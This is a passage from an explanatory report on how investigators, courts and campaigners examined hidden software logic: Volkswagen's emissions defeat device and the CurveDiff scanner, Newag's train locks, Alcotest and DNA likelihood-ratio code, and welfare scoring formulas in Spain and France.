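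The detector set a variable to 1 for a possible test and 0 for normal driving, and other parts of the software used it to choose between two sets of values. Some of these values controlled how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculation greatly reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the company had to meet a standard of 120,000. Running the engine cleanly only during tests reduced the wear on the filter.

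The detector also became more elaborate over the years. Function sheets from 2005 and 2006 show no curves, a sheet from May 2007 shows five pairs, sheets from 2009 show seven, and firmware released for the Passat in December 2014 had ten. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions when that firmware came out. Three of its ten profiles had an extra check: the software ruled them out if the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second, since nobody needs to steer on a dynamometer. It's very hard to think of an innocent reason for an engine to change its emission controls because the driver has turned a corner, so these few lines are stronger evidence of intent than exhaust measurements.

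It is harder to tell whose intent the code reflects. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers write any of the controller's code. Bosch writes it, and the carmaker then adjusts it for each model by setting constants, including the curves. Contag and colleagues saw strong evidence that Bosch had created the device and that Volkswagen had enabled it. A carmaker could also disable a profile by giving it curves that no drive could match. Someone who read Bosch's source code without the constants would have found a test detector but could not have told which cars used it. Firmware is much harder to read than source code, but it is better evidence than source code alone because it contains both the code and these constants.

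### Searching 963 firmware images

Reading one firmware image by hand takes expert labour, so Contag and colleagues wrote a static analysis tool, CurveDiff, to search for the detector automatically. The tool relies on a standard routine in the controller's operating system that takes a curve and a position along it and returns the curve's height at that point. Engine software uses this routine constantly for legitimate purposes.

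CurveDiff first translates the machine code into a form in which each variable is assigned a value in only one place, so that the tool can trace where each value comes from and where it is used. It then looks for two calls to the curve routine that take the same input but use different curves, and whose results are the lower and upper limits in a check on another value. In Volkswagen's detector, the shared input is time and the value being checked is distance. Finally, CurveDiff extracts the two curves and compares them with the official test cycles, which it first converts from speed to distance. It ignores the last tenth of each cycle because some of Volkswagen's curves end shortly before the test does, when a change in emissions would probably go unnoticed.

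Engineers might want an upper and a lower curve for many reasons, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for curves that closely follow a government's emissions test.

The team ran CurveDiff on 963 images from the Volkswagen group and completed the analysis for 924, typically in less than two minutes per image. The tool found the detector in 406 of the 924 (44%), and at least one profile was active in 333 of those. In 247 images, it could also confirm that the detector influenced the settings for exhaust recirculation. It could not measure how much extra pollution resulted, which still requires testing a car. Some images with matching curves dated from 2016, after Volkswagen's admission, but that doesn't prove the company was still cheating, because other conditions can affect whether the device operates.

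CurveDiff could do all this because Contag and colleagues already knew what to look for. Volkswagen had confessed, and one of them, Felix Domke, had already presented an analysis of one model with Daniel Lange. The tool would have missed a detector built on a different principle, and the same paper describes one. In February 2016 Fiat Chrysler stated that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. A week later the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe alleged that the Fiat 500X exceeded emission limits. Contag and colleagues found no acoustic condition or test curves in the car's firmware and function sheet.

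Reading by hand, they found a timer. The car traps nitrogen oxides in a catalyst that the engine must regularly purge, which uses extra fuel. The function sheet showed two parallel sets of rules for purging, one labelled "homologation" (official approval of a vehicle for sale) and the other "real driving". The homologation rules could start a purge only in the first 1,600 seconds (just under 27 minutes) after the engine started, about the length of the standard tests. After that the car purged less often. The labels made the purpose of the rules nearly obvious to anyone with the function sheet. When the paper appeared, Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged that the car had a defeat device.

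### Trains that would not restart

In Poland, the first sign of trouble was much easier to notice. Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in the south-west, used 11 Impuls trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag, and an independent workshop, SPS, won the contract to maintain them. In 2022, trains that SPS had serviced would not start, though nothing indicated an error. RailTarget reports that when SPS coupled a working train to one of them to tow it away, the working train stopped too. A workshop in Szczecin had a similar breakdown. With more than half of its Impuls trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one.

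SPS had to pay penalties that eventually reached 2 million złoty (€462,000), according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains to gain more* (2023). The railway concluded that the workshop lacked the skill to service modern trains and sent them back to Newag, which charged an additional fee and found that they worked.

SPS then hired Jakub Stępniewicz, Sergiusz Bazański and Michał Kowalczyk, three members of the Polish hacking group Dragon Sector. *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, reports that their analysis took two months. The hackers copied the program out of the trains' controllers and decompiled it, turning machine code back into something closer to readable source code. Gizmodo's *How a group of train hackers exposed a right to repair nightmare* adds that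 they located the locks by comparing code from working trains with code from locked ones.

They reported several conditions, which differed from train to train. Woźniak's *Newag admits* (2024) describes some that compared the train's GPS position with areas covering independent workshops. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* reports that a train locked after ten days inside such an area. Another condition was standing still for more than 21 days, which is unusual for a train in service but normal during a major overhaul. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* mentions trains that failed after travelling a million kilometres.

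One lock stopped train 31WE-015 every year on 21 November, released it on 1 December, stopped it again on 21 December and released it on 1 January. This pattern would result if a programmer wanted the lock to begin on 21 November but tested separately whether the month was at least 11 and the day was at least 21. The lock would then lift on 1 December because 1 is less than 21. An independent workshop had been due to service this train in November 2021.

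A rule about idle time could have a legitimate purpose, such as making staff inspect a train that has stood unused, but a rule that disables a train inside a competitor's workshop is much harder to defend. The conditions also explained why the breakdowns followed maintenance by other companies, and anybody could test predictions based on them against the trains' history.

Dragon Sector got most of the trains moving without altering the program, by changing values in the memory where a controller keeps its settings. They left 31WE-015 as it was because its lock depended on the date rather than a stored value. Removing the lock would have meant altering the software, and the train would then have needed a new certificate before it could legally run.

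### Newag's denial and the court cases

Newag denies that it put any locks in the trains. In April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that no such function existed in the company's source code. Newag's *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), a white paper on the affair, says the company cannot take responsibility for system anomalies caused by unauthorised interference and hacking.

SPS hired the hackers after the trains had stopped, which contradicts the suggestion that they caused the failures. The suggestion also conflicts with Newag's own lawsuit against them, in which the company states that their work did not involve installing any modified software. Newag has separately suggested that competitors tampered with the trains. A competitor could have done so in principle, but independent workshops had little to gain from trains breaking down in their care. Poland's national computer emergency team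 considered Dragon Sector's conclusions trustworthy.

A second system on the trains makes the denial even harder to believe. Woźniak writes that the screens in the driver's cab, which run separate software, apparently displayed a copyright warning when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days, the same period that triggered the lock. Newag's white paper cites these warnings as proof that the hackers knew they were infringing copyright. When Woźniak asked what triggered the warnings, Newag replied that it didn't know because it hadn't written them.

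The statement about the source code may even be true of the files Newag had in mind. If so, an inspector who asked the company for its source code would have found no locks in it, even though the trains in the workshop could not run. Dragon Sector avoided this problem, and the need for build verification, by taking the program from the trains themselves.

That choice also exposed them to a lawsuit. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag sued in Warsaw, alleging defamation and copyright infringement by SPS and the hackers. The company is seeking almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million) in the copyright case, which opened on 28 August 2024. The judge refused its request to hold the trial in private.

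The copyright dispute depends partly on *Top System* (C-13/20), an earlier ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that allows the lawful purchaser of a program to decompile it to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops the software from working properly. Newag argues that the hackers only changed stored values, so they corrected no error and did not need to decompile the program. Woźniak objects that they could not have known which values to change without first understanding the program. That seems right as a matter of engineering, though the court may not accept it as a matter of law. If Newag's argument succeeds, investigating a suspicious machine will be legally riskier when the repair turns out to be simple.

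Polish competition and law enforcement authorities have also taken up the affair. In March 2024 Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began to audit a regional government's purchase of 17 Newag trains. The bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* says the audit covers technical solutions Newag may have used. The status of these proceedings in 2026 is unclear. When Woźniak described the copyright case in October 2024, the trial had only just begun and no court had decided who wrote the locks.

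### Whether a routine inspection would have found them

In both cases, the people reading the code began with a machine that was already misbehaving. They could trace a particular output back through the program and test any condition they found by checking whether it explained when the trouble occurred. An inspector who examines every new model before anyone complains has no known misbehaviour to trace or test against.

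The Volkswagen function sheet that contains the acoustic condition runs to 8,771 pages (Fiat's runs to 12,547), and the diagram of the test detector is on page 3,102. Diesel engines are noisy, so a block called the acoustic condition that adjusts fuel injection would not look odd, and an inspector reading from page one would probably have moved on.

An inspector might have done better by picking an emission control and asking what could turn it down. By 2009 the sheets' cross-references listed the acoustic condition in the parts of the software that managed air supply, fuel pressure, the soot filter and smoke, so there were several routes to the same block. Plotting the block's curves over the official test cycles would have revealed its purpose.

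From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose software sent the engine a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. Emissions tests at the time ran with the air conditioning off, and on the road the cars exceeded the carbon monoxide limit. The company paid an $11 million fine and recalled them. But it had added the rule to fix a stalling problem, and code that responds to the air conditioning looks ordinary, so an inspector who flagged every line like it would raise many false alarms.

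Newag's locks would probably have been easier to spot, since a train's control program has few good reasons to contain the coordinates of a repair shop. An inspector would still have needed to look up the coordinates and, more importantly, to examine the right version of the program. Radio Kraków reports that the experts allege Newag introduced the faults in 2022. If they are right, an inspection when the trains were delivered would not have found them. Woźniak proposes that public bodies should receive the source code of the machines they buy, with permission to modify it. That would help an operator repair a broken train, but a manufacturer that wanted to hide a lock could leave it out of the copy it handed over.

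Routine checks of behaviour seem the better first step, if the manufacturer cannot predict them. The West Virginia study was such a check. It had no suspect in mind, and it worked because driving on Californian roads differs from a dynamometer test. Volkswagen's software had contained test curves since at least 2007, and eight years of official laboratory tests had not exposed them. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," said Kirill Levchenko, who co-wrote the firmware study, in a UC San Diego announcement.

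Once investigators understand a trick, they can scan for it routinely with little effort, and a regulator could run something like CurveDiff on every firmware update. This would catch a manufacturer that reused Volkswagen's method. But Contag and colleagues note that a car could also recognise a test from its speed, its torque, or the temperature and air pressure of the laboratory. A manufacturer that knew what the scanner looked for could use one of those signals instead, just as Volkswagen designed its software around a published test.

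## Breath-test and DNA software examined in criminal courts

A defendant in a criminal trial often knows only that a program produced a number the prosecution relies on, whereas the people who read the Volkswagen and Polish train software already knew that something was wrong. Some American courts have let defence experts read the code that produced such numbers, mostly to look for mistakes rather than cheating. Experts for the other side then dispute the findings, so the court records show which alleged faults withstood challenge.

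### How the Alcotest calculates a result

The Alcotest 7110 is a breath tester that Draeger makes for police. It measures alcohol in the breath, but New Jersey's drunk-driving law limits alcohol in the blood, so the device converts its reading by assuming that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as an equal volume of breath. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted this ratio because it underestimates blood alcohol in the vast majority of people.

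The Alcotest measures each breath in two ways. One sensor detects how much infrared energy the alcohol absorbs, and a fuel cell turns a little of the alcohol into an electric current. A driver normally gives two breaths, which makes four readings. If the four agree closely enough, it reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so 0.079% becomes 0.07%. The legal limit is 0.08%. If the readings differ too much, the driver has to give a third breath.

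### What the reviewers of the Alcotest found

Twenty drivers facing charges in Middlesex County challenged the Alcotest. Draeger refused to show them the source code, so the retired judge the court had appointed to hear the evidence relied on black-box tests with samples of known concentration. In February 2007, the judge found the Alcotest reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and the court sent it back for a review of the code. The two sides couldn't agree on a reviewer, so the drivers hired Base One and Draeger hired SysTest.

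Base One found 19,400 potential errors, according to *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code*, a partisan account from the drivers' side. Lint, a common checking tool, flagged three in every five lines. The software ignored an out-of-range airflow measurement unless it occurred 32 times in a row, and Draeger had switched off a feature that detects when the processor tries to carry out an illegal instruction. In *Software Problems with a Breath Alcohol Detector*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the code "terrible". SysTest also found the code badly written but saw no sign that anyone had meant to falsify results, though according to the summary it looked only for malicious code.

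A reader can find the right lines of code and still misjudge what they do, as one of the alleged faults shows. As a breath continues, the program averages the first two infrared readings, then averages the result with the third reading, and so on. With four readings, the last counts for half of the result, the third for a quarter, and the first two for an eighth each. The drivers' summary wrongly says that the first reading gets more weight than later ones. The court thought the actual weighting sensible, because the last air to leave the lungs comes from deepest inside them and best reflects the alcohol in the blood.

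The court considered four main issues in the code and decided that only one could put a wrong result on the printout. Draeger's expert, Bruce Geller, had found this error, and Draeger's programmer, Brian Shaffer, admitted writing it. After a third breath the device has six readings, but the program had set aside room for only four, so it left out the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. If that reading was the lowest, the program reported the next lowest instead.

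Suppose a driver's first breath gives readings of 0.101 and 0.102, the second gives 0.080 (infrared) and 0.079 (fuel cell), and the third gives 0.084 and 0.083. The first two breaths differ too much, so the device requires the third, which agrees well with the second. The correct result is 0.079, reported as 0.07, which is below the limit. With the fault, the device omits the 0.079 reading and reports 0.08, which is enough for a conviction.

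The printout still listed all six readings correctly, so the court kept the old results as evidence. But it ordered the state to recalculate every three-breath test with a worksheet and to have the code corrected.

Both teams of reviewers, from professional firms with the full source code, also missed a deliberate change to a key reading, which is good evidence that expert readers miss things. Near the end of his testimony, Shaffer revealed that the program adjusts for ageing fuel cells, which react more slowly and so give readings that are too low. If a check with a known solution shows this happening, the program raises the driver's fuel-cell readings by up to a quarter of the gap between them and the infrared readings. Draeger had advertised the two measurements as independent, but because of this adjustment they were not entirely independent. The court accepted the adjustment as scientifically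 sound, partly because the device had measured known solutions accurately, but ordered the state to recalibrate its devices every six months instead of every year.

A different problem probably affected more drivers. The state had doubled the range within which the four readings from a two-breath test had to fall for the device to accept them. In the court's example, the readings were 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, which average 0.086. Under the narrower range the court approved, all four should have fallen between 0.081 and 0.091, but the device would have accepted the test despite the 0.080 reading and reported 0.08. The court ruled that results outside the narrower range could not prove a charge on their own.

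The program did what the state wanted, so this was not a coding fault. It had also come up in the first hearings, before the drivers' experts had seen any source code. Most of the 19,400 potential errors had no demonstrated effect on anybody's result. Counting faults in code therefore does not measure how often a program produces harmful outputs.

Reading the Alcotest's source code again would not have revealed a later problem, which was in how some of the devices were calibrated. According to a law firm's article, *Over 20,000 DWI Charges Undermined by Alcotest, NJ Supreme Court Rules*, a state police sergeant, Marc Dennis, had calibrated them without the thermometer that the 2008 ruling required. The New Jersey Supreme Court took up the matter in 2018.

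### Likelihood ratios for mixed DNA

Analysts can compare one person's DNA with a suspect's fairly directly. At each of a set of places in the genome, called loci, a person has two genetic variants, or alleles, one from each parent, and the analyst checks whether they match. A swab from a gun may contain traces from several people, whose alleles overlap. Some alleles fail to show up, and contamination adds others. Programs for "probabilistic genotyping" deal with such mixtures by calculating a likelihood ratio:

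LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the evidence, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the mixture, and Hd is the defence's hypothesis that an unrelated person contributed instead. If the alleles observed at one locus have probability 0.8 under Hp and 0.04 under Hd, the ratio for that locus is 0.8 / 0.04 = 20. The program multiplies the ratios for all the loci. If a second locus gives 10 and a third gives 0.1, the overall ratio is 20 × 10 × 0.1 = 20. The evidence favours Hp if the overall ratio is above 1 and Hd if it is below 1.

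A likelihood ratio of 20 multiplies the odds that the suspect's DNA is in the mixture by 20, which is different from making those odds 20 to 1. If the suspect starts as one of 1,001 equally likely people, the odds rise from 1:1,000 to 1:50. Fenton, Jamieson and colleagues (2020), in *On the limitations of probabilistic claims about the probative value*, warn that even a high ratio might not support the prosecution's hypothesis. The ratio compares only two explanations, and it can be high when neither is true, for example because the DNA came from the suspect's brother.

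### The data that New York's program dropped

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010 and used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. For more than five years the office refused to let defence experts see the program, even under a court order protecting its secrecy. In 2016 a federal judge made the office hand over the source code. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, describes what followed. Its co-author Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer, had reviewed the code for the defence.

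The reviewers found a function named CheckFrequencyForRemoval. For each locus, it adds up the frequencies of the observed alleles in each of four population groups. If the total reaches 97% in any group, the program removes that locus from the whole comparison without reporting the removal. These totals should never exceed 100%, but some did. The office responded by discarding the data instead of fixing the cause.

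In the example above, removing the third locus would raise the ratio from 20 to 200. On the office's verbal scale, support for the prosecution's hypothesis would go from "moderate" to "strong". Removing the first locus instead would lower the ratio to 1, which the office calls inconclusive.

The function contradicted both the published description of FST and sworn testimony about it. New York's forensic science commission had approved the program based on a validation study that tested it on 439 mixtures whose contributors the office knew. The office put FST into use in April 2011, soon took it offline for maintenance, and brought it back in June with changes. It did not tell the commission about the new function. An assistant director later swore that the office had not needed to, because the modification had not affected the methodology.

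In October 2017 Judge Valerie Caproni unsealed the code at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published it (Route Fifty, *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence*, 2017). Matthews and colleagues then used it to run FST on the office's own validation samples, once with the function and once without it. The function dropped data in 104 of the 439 mixtures (24%), which makes the assistant director's statement very hard to defend.

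The effect on outcomes was smaller. Matthews and colleagues made 28,000 comparisons between 40 of the affected mixtures and the profiles of 700 people who had not contributed to them. They report that the function skewed ratios towards wrongly including non-contributors, and that five correct exclusions became false inclusions. But about as many false inclusions became correct exclusions, and their tally shows 23 false inclusions both with the function on and with it off. Among actual contributors, three correct inclusions became false exclusions and one result improved.

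The code review revealed that the office had used a method it had not disclosed, but the later tests do not show that this function made FST much more dangerous to innocent people overall. It could still have seriously harmed one of the five, who would have had no way of knowing about it. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the office had set out to disadvantage defendants, and blamed a "sloppy" fix.

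### How the STRmix errors came to light

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division cited FST and another DNA program, STRmix, to show why independent experts should review source code. According to the court, STRmix's owner had to reveal the code in 2015, and analysts then discovered errors that produced misleading results. In a brief, the computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews said that a review had found at least 13 coding faults. One of them affected 60 criminal cases, 24 of which needed new likelihood ratios.

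Two faults in STRmix, which its developers call miscodes, had drawn attention by 2015. STRmix (2016) says in a statement that an outside laboratory found the first by repeating the program's calculations by hand, and that no expert statement had to change as a result. In a letter to users, STRmix explains that the program had been counting the suspect's alleles twice, but only when the calculation allowed for shared ancestry and the prosecution's hypothesis included unknown contributors as well as the suspect.

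The second fault was more serious. Queensland Health, an Australian user of the program, reported it in December 2014, and the developers say they sent a correction within a week. They estimated that the fault very rarely affected results but could make a ratio about ten times too high or too low.

Thirteen days after the *Pickett* ruling, STRmix (2021) objected that some of the briefs' statements about the program were incorrect. The developers have an interest in saying so, but their account of the two faults was specific and dates from five years before the ruling. The program therefore seems a weak example of what outsiders find by reading code. It is also weak evidence for validation, because the laboratory that found the first fault did so by checking the program against its published formula, which requires neither the source code nor a set of known samples.

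A later entry in STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* is a better argument for repeated inspection. Some calculations involved more than 2,147,483,647 steps, the largest number the software had set aside space to store. The developers fixed this in the version 2.3 series, then accidentally undid the fix while making the code more efficient, so the fault was present again from version 2.4 to version 2.7.0. It rarely occurred, and usually produced an error message instead of a wrong ratio. Still, a reviewer who had approved version 2.3 could not have told a court whether version 2.4 had the same fault.

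### Validation or source code

The defendant in *Pickett* faced a murder charge over a shooting in Jersey City in April 2017. Swabs from a revolver were unsuitable for traditional DNA analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, which makes the program TrueAllele. The program identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the gun. Before cross-examining the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, the defence asked for the source code.

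Perlin replied that inspecting the code was unnecessary because more than 30 validation studies and publications had already tested TrueAllele. The company also let people try the program online. The code had about 170,000 lines of dense mathematics, and Perlin estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. His estimate assumes that someone reads every line at the same speed, without tools or any idea where to look. New Jersey's attorney general added that courts elsewhere had accepted TrueAllele without inspecting its code.

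Heimdahl and Matthews answered that 35 of the 36 validation studies involved people from Cybergenetics or law enforcement agencies. The studies also used relatively few samples, and a program that gets those right can still fail on others. Upturn, an organisation that studies technology and justice, pointed out that the version of the program used on Pickett's evidence came out after all of the studies. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president had called for independent tests of whether such methods are valid and whether the software implements them correctly.

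The breath-test case partly supports the developers. Accurate readings of many solutions with known alcohol concentrations are strong evidence that the sensors and most of the code work. But the overflow fault occurred after the sensors had taken their measurements, when the program chose among six readings. Tests with known solutions would not reach it unless they included a third breath.

Validation is less informative for DNA software. Even when a laboratory knows whose DNA is in a sample, scientists generally hold that there is no correct likelihood ratio, as Matthews and colleagues explain. A study can therefore show that a program usually points towards contributors and away from everyone else, but not that a ratio of 1,000 should have been 100.

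Cybergenetics describes a federal drug case in which TrueAllele gave likelihood ratios of about a millionth, strong evidence that the accused man's DNA was absent, while STRmix gave ratios near a tenth, which are weak evidence. The company says that both programs were right, because STRmix had used only about 10% of the data. Even if that is true, a jury's impression of the evidence would have depended heavily on which figure it heard. A gap of that size can arise without a coding fault in either program. To explain it, experts have to compare the programs' models and data, and source code is useful mainly for checking that a program follows the model its developers describe.

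FST failed that check. Validation could have caught the problem, since nearly a quarter of the office's own samples triggered the function, but only if the office had repeated the study after changing the program and published the difference. The defence experts found the function by reading the code, and later tests measured its effect, so a court that allowed only one kind of examination would have learned much less.

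### The terms of access

The Appellate Division ruled that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the source code of novel DNA software, under an order protecting its secrecy, before the court decides whether the science is reliable. The defendant should also get the records of testing, design, bugs and changes. Judges have to consider the reasons for the request, how specific it is and how to protect the company's property. The court did not find any fault in TrueAllele, the software in the case.

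By then the state had said it was willing to let the defence see the code, so much of the dispute was about the conditions. Cybergenetics had offered to let one expert view it where and when the company chose, with a supervisor present and a video camera running. The expert could take only handwritten notes and had to surrender them afterwards, though the company later dropped that requirement. Any breach would bring an automatic $1 million penalty.

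Adams, who was also Pickett's expert, objected most strongly to the ban on compiling or running the code. The terms also barred emailing specialists in biology or statistics, and Adams doubted that any expert would accept the liability they imposed. The defence proposed a stand-alone computer on which the expert could use any necessary software and copy relevant lines into a sealed report.

The ban on running the code would have mattered a great deal in the FST case. Someone with a pen and paper could have found CheckFrequencyForRemoval and worked out that it might drop helpful evidence, but not that it did so in 104 of 439 samples, or that the false inclusions it added were balanced by others it removed. Supervised reading without running the code can suggest that a program is wrong but cannot show how much the error matters, which is bad for the defendant and for a developer whose code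 is sound.

Forensic Research Group's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test* reports that New Jersey's contract to buy the Alcotest 7110 barred the state from running "reverse engineering" tests on it.

A right of access also does little good if nobody can pay for the experts. New Jersey replaced the 7110 with the Alcotest 9510, and in May 2023 the state's Supreme Court ordered a new examination of the 9510's reliability in the case of a driver, Colleen Cunningham. The court also put a limited hold on prosecutions that used the device. Cunningham was not poor enough to qualify for public funding and asked the state to pay for the defence experts. The judge conducting the examination agreed, but the Supreme Court overruled the judge and refused later requests. Cunningham withdrew the challenge after more than two years of argument, mostly about money.

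The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Notice and Order* (2025), issued on 19 December, dismissed the case and let the prosecutions go ahead without deciding whether the 9510 is reliable. Other drivers can still challenge the device in their own cases.

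## Welfare scoring in Spain, France and the Netherlands

People who lose a benefit because of a computer program rarely get a trial at which an expert can examine it. In Europe, journalists and campaigners have instead used freedom of information requests to investigate such systems. These include a Spanish program that applies eligibility rules set out in law, a French formula that weighs a few dozen facts about each household, and a Rotterdam model that passed every claimant through 500 decision trees. Source code explains most of what the Spanish program does but very little of what the Rotterdam model did.

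### BOSCO and the electricity discount

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. The ministry responsible for energy uses a program called BOSCO to check applications by comparing each applicant's data with the legal conditions. BOSCO doesn't need learned parameters because legislators have already decided who qualifies.

For the same reason, outsiders can find errors without seeing the code. If BOSCO refuses somebody who meets the legal conditions, either the program or its data is wrong. Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public institutions, found that BOSCO had denied the discount to people entitled to it (*The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code*, 2024). The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026) describes an applicant whom BOSCO wrongly rejected without any human involvement.

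A single wrongful refusal shows that a program has a fault, but the source code can show how far the fault extends. Suppose the law entitles every large family to a benefit whatever its income, but the program first looks up each applicant's income with the tax office and refuses anyone whose figure it can't get. A reader of the code could find the misplaced check and work out which applicants it affects. According to FSFE, Civio wanted the code for roughly this purpose, to confirm the accounts it had received and to look for other malfunctions.

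Civio also asked for the technical specifications and test results but got no reply from the ministry, according to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance's *Source code of the telematic application of the social bond*. The council, which hears complaints about refused requests, upheld only part of Civio's complaint because it considered that intellectual property law protected the source code. The ministry then released a functional analysis of BOSCO and a set of use cases, which are in the case file in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

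A functional analysis is a specification, like those that the 1984 airline rule opened to inspection. If it departs from the law, a reader can find that error without the code. If it follows the law and applicants are still wrongly refused, the fault lies in the code or the incoming data, and the specification can't show which.

Once the dispute reached the courts, the government added a security argument. In 2024 Spain's National Court refused access again, upholding a government report which claimed that knowledge of the code would let people attack BOSCO's systems, mine cryptocurrency and even reach the Tax Agency's data. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) responds that the government had not raised security before the Council and had never explained why it couldn't remove the sensitive parts and release the rest. The second objection is strong, because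 Civio mainly needed the lines that test applicants against the legal conditions, and those are unlikely to help anyone break into the Tax Agency's systems.

On 11 September 2025, after seven years of refusals and appeals, the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. According to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), the Court held that public algorithms affecting people's rights must be transparent, and that governments cannot use national security or intellectual property as an automatic defence.

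Civio wrote in its management report for 2025 that it still didn't have BOSCO's code at the end of the year, so whatever it knew about BOSCO's errors by then came from other sources. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that by August Civio was preparing new requests, and that its priorities included programs used in social security and public employment services. It is unclear whether the ministry has handed over BOSCO's code since.

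### The same code with different coefficients

Legislation doesn't set a correct risk score for each claimant, so nobody can check a score in the way that Civio checked BOSCO. Many such scores come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method. With a single input, the formula is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1x)))

Here x represents a fact about the claimant. For example, x could be 1 for someone whose income varies from month to month and 0 for everyone else. Statistical software chooses the learned parameters b0 and b1 to fit the results of past checks. The rest of the formula converts the sum b0 + b1x into a number between 0 and 1.

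Suppose b0 is −2 and a claimant's x is 1. The sum is −2 and the score 0.12 if b1 is 0, but the sum is −0.5 and the score 0.38 if b1 is 1.5. An agency that checks everyone who scores above 0.3 would check this person only if b1 is 1.5, although the code is the same in both cases.

Even with the coefficients, an auditor can't tell how the score treats different groups. Suppose x is 1 for 40% of single parents and 10% of couples. When b1 is 1.5, the agency checks 40% of the single parents and 10% of the couples, so single parents are four times as likely to be checked. If x were 1 for 20% of each group, the agency would check both groups at the same rate. The formula doesn't contain these percentages, so the auditor has to get them from population data. To judge whether the extra checks on single parents were justified, the auditor would also need to know how many people in each group had been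 overpaid.

### The older French code

France's family benefits fund, CNAF, pays 13.8 million households a month through its local branches. Software scores each household every month, and inspectors work from a list with the highest scores at the top. The score estimates the risk of an overpayment, which usually results from a mistake in a claimant's declarations. The fund did not train the formula to predict fraud, which requires intent.

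La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, asked the fund for the code. The fund objected that fraudsters could use it to put together convincing files, and at first sent a version with nearly all the variable names blacked out. After the national commission on access to administrative documents intervened, the fund supplied more readable code for two old versions, used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018. La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* notes that six variables remained hidden in the earlier version and three in the later one.

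These files included the coefficients, which made them far more informative than code alone. According to a written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the coefficients ranged from −0.81 to +0.89, and the program added them up and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. Readers could therefore see what raised a score, such as a low income, unemployment, claiming the minimum income benefit (RSA) or spending a large share of income on rent. One of the biggest increases applied to people who worked while receiving the disability allowance. The roughly forty inputs also included how often claimants logged in to the fund's website and how many emails they exchanged with it.

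La Quadrature also listed living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, but this item is less certain than the others. The variable was apparently one of the hidden ones, and the group inferred it from a letter the fund had sent to the commission.

A director of one local branch had defended the algorithm as neutral, and even as "the opposite of discrimination", because nobody could explain why it picked a particular file. That argument fails because the coefficients can be used to explain the choice. The fund also maintained that the poorest people do not always have the highest scores, since the formula uses more than financial data. La Quadrature tested this by filling in about thirty variables for each of five invented households with two children: an affluent family, a couple both on the minimum wage, a single parent on the minimum wage, a couple on RSA, and a family with a disabled worker.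 The affluent family scored far lower than the couple on RSA or the family with a disabled worker.

The formula also penalised single parents, although it had no variable for single parenthood. One of its inputs was the total number of months the adults in a household had worked over the past year, which can reach 24 for a couple but only 12 for a single parent. Searching the code for "single mother" would not have revealed this effect. La Quadrature found it by working out how the formula treated a household with one adult.

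An event such as a house move adds the same amount to everybody's total, but the shape of the formula means that it raises some scores more than others. Adding 0.8 to a total of −5 raises the score from 0.007 to 0.015, while adding it to a total of −0.5 raises the score from 0.38 to 0.57. An affluent household can move house without coming near a check, but La Quadrature pointed out that the same move may be enough to trigger one for a household on RSA.

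La Quadrature acknowledged that its simulations required many assumptions and offered the scores only as an indication. They show how the formula treats five invented households, but not how many real households resemble them. The group also argued that the debate over individual variables was largely beside the point. Overpayments mostly come from errors in declaring income for complicated means-tested benefits, so any formula that predicts them well will pick out people who claim those benefits. If the fund drops a controversial variable, it can usually find an acceptable one that serves the same purpose. This seems right, so a reader can learn a lot from what a score is meant to predict, even before seeing any code.

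### The new French score and the case against it

In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. In their application, available in translation from Amnesty International (2024), they challenged the fund's failure to answer a request to abandon the scoring, a silence that counts as a refusal in French law. Ten more organisations later joined the case, and the coalition wants the court to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice.

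On 15 January 2026 the fund published the four programs that calculate its new score, together with the coefficients and an explanatory note. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the fund filed a brief in which it still defended the secrecy of the current code, without mentioning the publication. It had not released the version in use when the organisations sued, which ran from late 2019 until January 2026.

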